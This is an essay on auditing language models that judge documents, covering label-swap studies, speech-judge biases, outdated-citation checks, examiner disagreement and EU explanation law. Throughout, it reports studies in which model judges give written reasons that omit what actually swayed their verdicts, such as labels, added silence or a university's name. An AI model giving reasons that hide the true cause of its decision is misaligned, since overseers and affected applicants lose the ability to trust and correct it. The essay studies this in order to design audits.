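The models also wrote many versions of the reasoning. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 versions mentioned it was close to 0.9 for Gemma, but below 0.5 for the two Llama models. For the other two kinds of hint, generating more versions hardly raised the chance of a mention. The figure for Gemma is uncertain because a language model checked whether each text mentioned the hint, and only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real. If the checker wrongly reported a mention in one text in ten, it would report at least one among 16 texts 81 per cent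 of the time, even if none did mention the hint. The lack of a similar rise for the other hints suggests that false alarms were not equally common everywhere, but they may still have inflated the result for the professor hint.

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning is sound, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what influenced a grade. If D raised the rating and the published reason omits it, it helps them little that one of 15 other versions might have mentioned it.

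### Changing only the labels

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, brought this question to models that judge documents. Five open models with seven to nine billion parameters compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers changed only the labels beside them. There were five conditions:

- Blind: the summaries had no labels.
- Truth: summary 1 had the label of a language model and summary 2 that of an older summarising program.
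- Flip: the two labels changed places.
- Placebo: the labels looked credible but contained no useful information.
- Reveal-after: the model judged the pair with the swapped labels, then saw the original ones and could revise its verdict.

In the main test, the same language model wrote both summaries, so even the "true" labels were arbitrary. Two people who checked 100 pairs found no clear winner in 94 and 92 of them. The table shows how often, in 1,000 comparisons, each judge preferred summary 1 when it gave its verdict directly.

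| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the judges did not simply follow them. A judge that favoured the language model's label should have chosen summary 2 more often when the labels were swapped. Instead, all five still chose summary 1 more often than they did without labels. The paper's separate figures for these shifts don't explain this result. For Mistral with swapped labels, the reported shift is 25 percentage points, but the counts in the table give 45.

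After seeing the corrected labels, the judges changed 76 to 85 per cent of their verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues attribute this to the labels. But Mistral had always chosen summary 1 under both sets of labels, so its 76 per cent must have another cause, perhaps being asked again. Asking again without changing the labels would have tested this.

### Whether the explanations followed the labels

Tapwal and colleagues also compared the explanations in cases where the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between the lists:

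distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. With misleading labels, the average distance was about 0.75 to 0.81, which the researchers interpret as substantial rewriting.

These values are hard to believe. A distance of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5, so two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries would point in largely opposite directions. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, which is a bigger change than a new label, the distance for direct verdicts was only 0.14 to 0.18. The larger figures may come from a different measure, such as the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

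The study's second measure was whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the side the label favoured or to a description of the other side. An average of 0.5 would mean no lean either way. The average was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama, and at most 0.10 for the rest, so none of the judges tended to write explanations that matched the labels. The study is therefore much better evidence that labels can change verdicts than that models rewrite their reasons to fit the labels.

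### Fixing the evidence before scoring

As a remedy, Tapwal and colleagues propose making the model commit to its evidence first. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with supporting quotations. It may not change these notes afterwards. It then gives scores based only on the notes, and the scores determine the verdict.

With this procedure, labels barely affected the verdicts, but the judges declared a tie in 82 to 94 per cent of comparisons, whatever the labels. Ties were usually the right answer, since the summaries were about equally good. But a judge that always declared a tie would also be unaffected by labels, and it would be useless. To rule this out, the researchers could have used the procedure on pairs where one summary was clearly better and reported how often the judges chose that summary.

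Simply asking the judge to consider the same four criteria did not stop the labels from influencing it. Without labels, 71 to 84 per cent of verdicts were ties. With the "true" labels, only 8 to 22 per cent were ties, and most of the rest favoured summary 1. The published prompt may be partly responsible, because it asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the judge could decide without first writing anything about the criteria.

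Even when the evidence is fixed, the judge can already see the labels when it writes its notes. The labels could influence which passages it quotes and how it describes them. The published prompt also tells the judge to use only the notes, but the summaries and labels stay in its input, where attention heads can still access them. It would be safer to give only the notes to a separate run of the model. The document could then affect the score only through the notes, although the choice of notes could still be biased.

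If the unwanted influence is a label or a university's name, removing it from the input is simpler. Fixed evidence is more useful for influences that are hard to remove, such as length. When one of the summaries was padded, direct verdicts shifted towards the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points, while verdicts based on fixed evidence shifted by at most 2.

### When the reason omits what changed

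Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, ran a more controlled test of written reasons on models that judge recorded speech. They changed one property of a recording at a time, so they knew what had caused any systematic shift in the verdicts. When two recordings were identical except that one was six decibels louder, all five models preferred the louder one, choosing it in 54 to 62 per cent of comparisons, with ties counted as half.

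The researchers then searched the reasons that one of these models, UniSRM, gave for words about loudness. None contained "loud", "loudness" or "volume", and under 1 per cent referred to amplitude, decibels or level. Every reason used general terms such as "naturalness" or "quality". UniSRM chose the louder recording in only 57.5 per cent of comparisons, so loudness probably decided a minority of its verdicts, and one would not expect it to appear in every reason.

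The researchers got a stronger result when they added a second of silence at each end of a recording. UniSRM chose the longer version in only 6.9 per cent of comparisons. The silence must have affected a large share of these verdicts, but none of the reasons mentioned silence and only 1.25 per cent referred to padding or to the start or end of the recording.

Repeated speech was a partial exception, because four models mentioned it in 6 to 28 per cent of their reasons. For one of them, the repeated version lost 78.5 per cent of the time when the reason mentioned the repetition and 59.7 per cent when it didn't. For another, the figures were 11.8 and 13.9 per cent, so mentioning the repetition made little difference to the verdict.

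Huo and colleagues distinguish between a reason that supports the verdict and one that identifies what changed it. A model might give "more natural" as its reason for preferring a recording, which is consistent with its verdict but doesn't identify silence as what made the difference. The keyword search could have missed indirect references to silence, since "prosody" might refer to pauses. But someone trying to correct the judge wouldn't learn from "prosody" that they should trim the recordings.

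### What only words can express

Written reasons can also express things that no heatmap can. A model might write: "Random allocation made the groups comparable, but so many patients left that they may no longer be." A heatmap could highlight A and C, but not the criterion that connects them or the inference that one fact weakens the other. A list of the sentences that influenced the model, as in the study of graded lessons, has the same limitation. Written reasons can also describe what is missing, such as an essay's conclusion, and whether a passage counted for or against the document.

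A reader can check a stated inference. If the model's reason is that too many patients left, changing "Forty" to "Four" should raise the rating. If its reason is that the study did not use random allocation, the reader can see from sentence A that the model made a mistake, which a highlight on A would not reveal.

Written reasons are also more informative when they mention a bad influence than when they don't. The review that counted the authors' university in a paper's favour gave readers good grounds to investigate. The university could still have influenced the verdict if the review had praised only the paper's methods.

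## What an audit of document judgements requires

Highlights and written reasons both leave open whether a passage changed the verdict. An audit answers that question by experiment, as earlier studies did when they swapped the affiliations on conference papers or the labels on summaries. The auditor changes one thing in many documents, has the model judge both versions and measures how far the verdicts move. The procedure has seven steps:

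1. State a claim about the model's reasons that an experiment could disprove.
2. Use highlights to suggest other possible causes.
3. Build matched pairs to test each claim.
4. Add harmless paraphrases as controls.
5. Run every version several times.
6. Compare the measured effect with the reason that the model states.
7. Record the model version, the prompt and every document.

### From a claim to a matched pair

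An auditor should test a claim that specifies an edit, a direction, a measurement and a kind of document, such as "Raising the reported dropout rate from 5 to 40 per cent lowers the expected rating of a trial report." A claim like "The model takes dropouts into account" is hard to disprove, because almost any result would fit it. The auditor should also decide in advance how large a change would matter, to avoid counting a tiny effect as confirmation.

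Heatmaps can help an auditor choose what to test. If one marks the sentence about the authors' university, the auditor can add a claim about affiliation to the list of claims to test. The heatmap doesn't have to be faithful for this purpose, since a false lead only adds some extra runs. But heatmaps miss causes such as an essay's length or a missing conclusion, so the list should also include influences that experts worry about and ones that researchers have found in other models. Each added claim raises the risk of a false alarm. If 20 edits have no effect, testing each at the 5 per cent level will still produce one apparent effect on average. The auditor can reduce this risk by using a stricter threshold or repeating the test on new documents.

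Building the pairs takes the most care. A trial report may give its dropout rate in the abstract, the results and a flow chart, and the patient numbers in its tables depend on it. If the auditor changes only one of these, the report contradicts itself, and the model may lower its rating for that reason. For affiliations, the auditor should use several universities on each side, because any single name has other associations, such as a country or a famous department.

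A paraphrase control rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. For example, "Five per cent of patients left before the end" could become "One patient in twenty dropped out before the end". The paraphrase should alter about as much text as the edit being tested, and a second person should check that the meaning is the same.

Repeated runs show how much the rating varies when nothing has changed. The auditor should mix runs of the two document versions in random order, so that an unannounced update to the model can't affect only one of them. The record should include the exact model version, date, settings and raw outputs, because a result for one model version may not hold for the next.

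### What each level of access allows

Each row of the table also includes the tests in the rows above it.

| Access | Tests it allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Matched pairs, paraphrases, repeated runs, removal of sentences, comparison with written reasons | Small effects need many runs, and the provider may change the model |
| Output probabilities | Expected rating from a single run, which makes random deletions and Shapley estimates cheaper | The interface may return only the likeliest tokens |
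| Full weights | Attention maps, gradients, relevance propagation, probes and activation patching, all on a fixed copy of the model | The work needs hardware and specialists, and maps still need checking against edits |

An auditor who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate the expected rating from one run, instead of averaging the printed ratings from many. For the study rated 3.2, ratings sampled from the model's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.93, so estimating the average with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 86 runs. If the interface always prints the most likely rating, every run would give a 3, and averaging would not recover the expected rating.

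Text access is often enough to support a claim about the model in general, because averaging over many documents reduces noise just as averaging over many runs does. Full weights are more useful for finding out how an influence reaches the rating, or for preserving the exact model that produced a disputed verdict.

### An audit on 200 pairs

Suppose an auditor tests the study-rating model on 200 trial reports. For each report, the auditor makes three matched pairs, one each for dropouts, affiliation and paraphrase, and measures the difference in expected rating within each pair. The figures are invented.

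| Edit | Average change | Standard deviation of differences | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout rate from 5% to 40% | −0.8 | 1.2 | −0.97 to −0.63 |
| Prestigious affiliation added | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| Paraphrase | −0.02 | 0.6 | −0.10 to 0.06 |

The interval is

average ± 1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. For dropouts, 1.2 / √200 is 0.085, and 1.96 times that is 0.17.

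If the edits are clean, the first row is good evidence that a higher dropout rate causes this model to rate reports like these lower. The second row shows that a prestigious affiliation raises ratings. Its average effect is more than half the size of the dropout effect, so affiliation with a leading university could offset much of the penalty for losing a third of the patients.

The paraphrase row helps to rule out rewording as the cause. Its average is close to zero, so rewording a report doesn't systematically raise or lower its rating. The auditor should also subtract the paraphrase effect from the affiliation effect within each report. The average difference is 0.52, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.68 if the two effects vary independently.

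The first row doesn't show that the model treated the number as a dropout rate. It might respond to any large percentage near the word "patients". A further control could change "Five per cent of patients lived outside the city" to "Forty per cent of patients lived outside the city". If that also lowered the rating by 0.8, the model's apparent sensitivity to dropouts would be a response to large percentages of patients, whatever they described.

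Suppose the model's stated reasons mention dropouts in 170 of the 200 reports with the high rate, but mention the university in only 4 of the 200 reports with the prestigious affiliation. The experiment confirmed both influences, but the reasons almost always omit the second. Someone who read only the reasons would have no grounds to remove author details from the reports, although the second row gives a strong reason to do so.

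### One applicant's case

The average effect of affiliation is 0.5, but the standard deviation of the differences is 1.0. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 31 per cent of the reports received a lower rating with the prestigious affiliation. Some of this spread is noise, since rewording alone produced a standard deviation of 0.6. With that noise removed (1.0² − 0.6² = 0.8²), prestige still lowered the rating of about 27 per cent of reports. The narrow interval from 0.36 to 0.64 is for the average over reports and gives very little information about the effect on any single report.

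A single matched pair wouldn't settle an individual case either. The change in rating after a harmless paraphrase has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the rating moves by more than 0.5 in about 40 per cent of reports. If changing the university in one applicant's report raised its rating by 0.5, the model could easily be responding to the change in wording rather than to the university.

Testing one document requires many versions of it. Suppose a funder accepts applications rated 3 or higher and rejects two from small colleges, both with an expected rating of 2.6. For each application, the auditor writes 20 paraphrases and makes two copies of each, one naming the small college and one naming a leading university. The auditor runs each copy through the model several times and averages its ratings, then takes the difference between the two averages for each paraphrase.

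| | Average gain from the leading university | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Rating with the leading university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.09 to 0.29 | 2.7 |
| Second applicant | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.41 to 0.79 | 3.2 |

With only 20 differences, the multiplier in the formula is 2.09 instead of 1.96. The first applicant would probably have scored below 3 with either affiliation. The second would probably have passed with the leading university, which is good grounds for an appeal. The model and the average bias are the same in both cases.

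This test depends on the 20 paraphrases being a fair sample of the ways to write the application. The funder also judged only one wording, so the auditor should run the original text many times with each affiliation. If identical runs give ratings on both sides of 3, chance helped to decide the application, and its content alone can't fully explain the decision.

### Outdated documents and the right reason

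Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, apply a similar design to a different task. Their study, from November 2026, tests whether models notice that an answer cites an outdated document. The documents are technical standards for the internet, whose publisher records exactly which standard replaced which. For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old standard and matched it with three correct answers:

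- A control cites the new standard.
- A date control cites the old standard, but the question asks about a date before the replacement.
- A decoy cites an older standard that a newer one updates without replacing, so the older one is still in force.

The date control detects judges that object to every old document. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but also 43 of the 48 citations that were correct on their date. The decoy detects judges that object whenever a newer document on the same subject exists. It serves the same purpose as the percentage of patients living outside the city in the invented audit.

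Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge said that the cited document had been replaced. This rule made little difference to the results for wrong answers when the judges could read both documents, but it made a large difference for correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to something in 19 of the 48 correct answers used as controls, but it never claimed that a document had been replaced or was not yet published. Counting every objection would have made Claude appear to reject 40 per cent of correct citations as outdated. The researchers suspect that the questions prompted these objections, because each question used the old standard's title while the answer cited a different document.

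In the pilot, when Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, without either document, it objected to all 24 outdated citations but gave the right reason for only 11. An audit that checked only the verdicts would have scored all 24 responses as correct.

The study also tested what the judges relied on when two sources of evidence conflicted. The judges could read the titles, dates and summaries of both standards, and in some conditions they also received a line from a record of replacements. The researchers deleted half of the replacements from this record, so for 24 outdated citations it wrongly listed the old standard as in force. The table shows how many of these 24 each judge identified as outdated.

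| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer errors with the record than without it, and most of the missed answers passed without comment. Changing the record's wording to the true statement "no replacement recorded" didn't help the judges catch the errors they had missed because of the record. The warning helped three judges catch most of those errors again, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 objected to none of the 48 decoys with the incomplete record and to 8 with the warning, the same number as with the documents alone. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, instead of weighing one against the other.

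An audit that used only complete records would have missed this weakness. With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but a program that only looked up the citation would have done as well. Similarly, if a model grading essays sees a teacher's provisional mark, its agreement with the teacher may show only that it copied the mark, so the auditor should include cases where the mark is wrong.

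The study also kept good records. The researchers fixed their main hypotheses and tests before the main runs, and stored the model version and a fingerprint of the test code with each set of replies. However, the service they used to run three of the judges didn't report its temperature setting, which limits how exactly anyone can repeat the work. When they repeated one set of 72 queries in the pilot, 30 replies changed but only one catch did. The choice of documents mattered more. In the pilot, Claude lost one of 11 catches when it received the incomplete record, but in the main test, with mostly different documents, it lost 8 of 17. A sample of 24 is therefore too small to rank the judges.

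### Which qualities sway a judge

Matched pairs test one suspected cause at a time. When an auditor doesn't know where to start, a survey of the judge's preferences can suggest candidates. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses to the same query. Each model chose the better response overall, and in separate queries it also judged which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the model's overall choice from its attribute judgements:

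probability of choosing response 1 = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here d describes which response has more of an attribute, w is the weight of that attribute, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability.

Two judges can agree about which response has more of each attribute and still prefer different responses. Suppose there are only two attributes, b is zero, and d is 1 if response 1 has more of an attribute and −1 if response 2 does. Response 1 is more correct and response 2 is more empathetic. A judge with weights of 1.0 for correctness and 1.5 for empathy has a sum of −0.5 and a 38 per cent probability of choosing response 1. If the weights are reversed, the probability is 62 per cent.

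Cao and colleagues found that when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which home workout was better, although all of them found the same one more specific. Agreement was lower on some important attributes, at 66.0 per cent for whether the final answer was correct and 64.2 per cent for factual accuracy.

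Each judge's weights were stable when the researchers estimated them from separate halves of the data, but the weights differed between judges. Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. An exam board that found such a pattern in its grading model would have an obvious feature to vary in a matched pair.

The weights can't replace that test. The researchers point out that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. Attributes also tend to occur together. If empathetic responses are usually longer, the weight for empathy may partly reflect a preference for length. Separating the two would require an edit that adds empathy without adding length. The formula assumes that the effects of attributes add up, so it can't represent a judge that rewards detail only when the facts are correct.

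A halo effect might also shape the attribute judgements. If it fully explained them, judges who preferred different responses would disagree about most attributes too. The 85.9 per cent agreement is good evidence against such a strong effect, although a weaker one could still distort the weights.

### Measuring the human standard

An audit can show that dropouts lower a rating by 0.8, but whether that is the right amount depends on how human assessors would rate the same reports, so their ratings need measuring too. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three qualified examiners mark the same 15 answers to questions from a mock Thai bar exam. Although each examiner had the official grading rules and a model answer, the three gave one answer marks of 1, 7 and 8 out of 10.

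The examiners agreed on the answer's content. Its conclusion was correct, but it didn't name Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which was decisive in the model answer. The grading rules allow a score of 0 to 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning. They don't specify which range applies when a decisive section is missing. One examiner treated the omission as fatal, while the other two thought the answer had covered the substance of the section without naming it.

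Two other answers with the same omission divided the examiners in the same way. Over all 15 answers, agreement was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the three disputed answers, the figures were 0.73 and 0.79. The 95 per cent interval for the examiners' 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71, so the estimate is imprecise, but their comments explain the disagreement well.

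The researchers then had 26 models mark the same answers. None consistently agreed with the stricter examiner on the three disputed answers, and 22 gave them an average mark of 5 or more. The models' agreement therefore doesn't show that theirs is the only reasonable mark. If an exam board chose the model that agreed most with the average examiner, it would tend to select one that doesn't apply the stricter reading, perhaps without knowing that the reading existed.

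Averaging the examiners' marks can also make a model look better than it is. The average of 1, 7 and 8 is 5.3, and the three leading models gave this answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Compared with that average, the models would look almost perfect, although no examiner gave a mark between 1 and 7. All three models' marks fell in a middle category, "acceptable" reasoning, that none of the examiners had used, whereas Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe the models as converging on the majority's reading.

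Having several examiners mark both versions of some matched pairs would give a better standard. If the missing section number were added to the disputed answer, the strict examiner would probably raise the mark a great deal and the others only slightly. The change in the model's mark would show whose reading of the answer is closest to the model's. For the trial reports, suppose that the assessors lower their ratings by between 0.3 and 1.2 when the dropout rate rises to 40 per cent. The model's change of −0.8 is then within the human range, and disagreement with one assessor would not be enough to call it an error.

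The Thai study also supports the rule about repeated runs. The researchers ran the three leading models three times at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always output its most likely token. Agreement between runs of the same model was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus but only 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

### What EU law requires

European law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had reached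 the opposite result.

The court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles the person to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling the person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result could be enough. A company that claims trade secret protection must give the protected information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

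This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It can still apply when a person signs off on the decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier ruling, from 2023, in which a credit score counted as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. By analogy, a model's grade might count if teachers almost always adopt it, but that is an interpretation. It is less clear that a rating of a study is a decision about its authors.

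The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Euronews (2025) lists evaluating school exams, analysing CVs and assessing loan applications among the high-risk uses. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these duties. The table gives the dates, as of December 2026, for uses of this kind.

| Provision of the AI Act | Main duty | Date of application |
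|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency | Providers must enable the organisations that use a system to interpret its output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, human oversight | People must be able to oversee the system and override it, and the organisation must assign competent people to do so | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86, explanation of individual decisions | The organisation must explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements to a person whom it significantly affects | 2 August 2026, though its present effect is uncertain |

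Article 86 covers more decisions than the GDPR rule in one respect. It also applies when a person makes the decision based on the system's output, as *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for organisations that use AI, points out. It could therefore cover a grade that a teacher sets after reading a model's rating.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 may already apply to exam grading, because the July regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX and keeps the general date. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III and don't apply to exam grading until December 2027, so Article 86 may not cover exam grading before then. The second reading seems more likely to me, but a court could reject it. The regulation also exempts systems already in use before December 2027 unless their design changes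 significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Whether a heatmap could be enough

Neither the CJEU's ruling nor the AI Act mentions heatmaps, so whether one could satisfy them is a matter of interpretation. A heatmap alone would probably fall short of what the ruling requires, because it marks places in a document without stating the principle that connects them to the verdict. The ruling also calls for a description of the procedure "actually" applied, which an unfaithful heatmap doesn't give.

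The single-document test is closer to the court's suggestion. Its result could be stated as "With a dropout rate of 5 per cent instead of 40, this study would have received 3.9 instead of 3.1." The applicant could understand this and use it to challenge the decision. But the court was discussing a credit profile built from separate items of personal data, and it left the assessment to the national court. A document has no fixed list of items to vary, so someone has to choose which changes to report. An organisation could truthfully report the effect of dropouts without ever testing the effect of affiliation.

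Under Articles 13 and 14, a heatmap could be one of the tools that help a teacher or assessor interpret the output. It would need instructions that explain what the colours mean and how the method performed in deletion tests on the model being used. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system should also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and a convincing but untested heatmap could strengthen that tendency.

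A heatmap would be at most part of the explanation that Article 86 requires. A student couldn't learn from it whether the teacher had read the essay, whether the teacher could overrule the model, or how much the model's rating counted towards the final grade.
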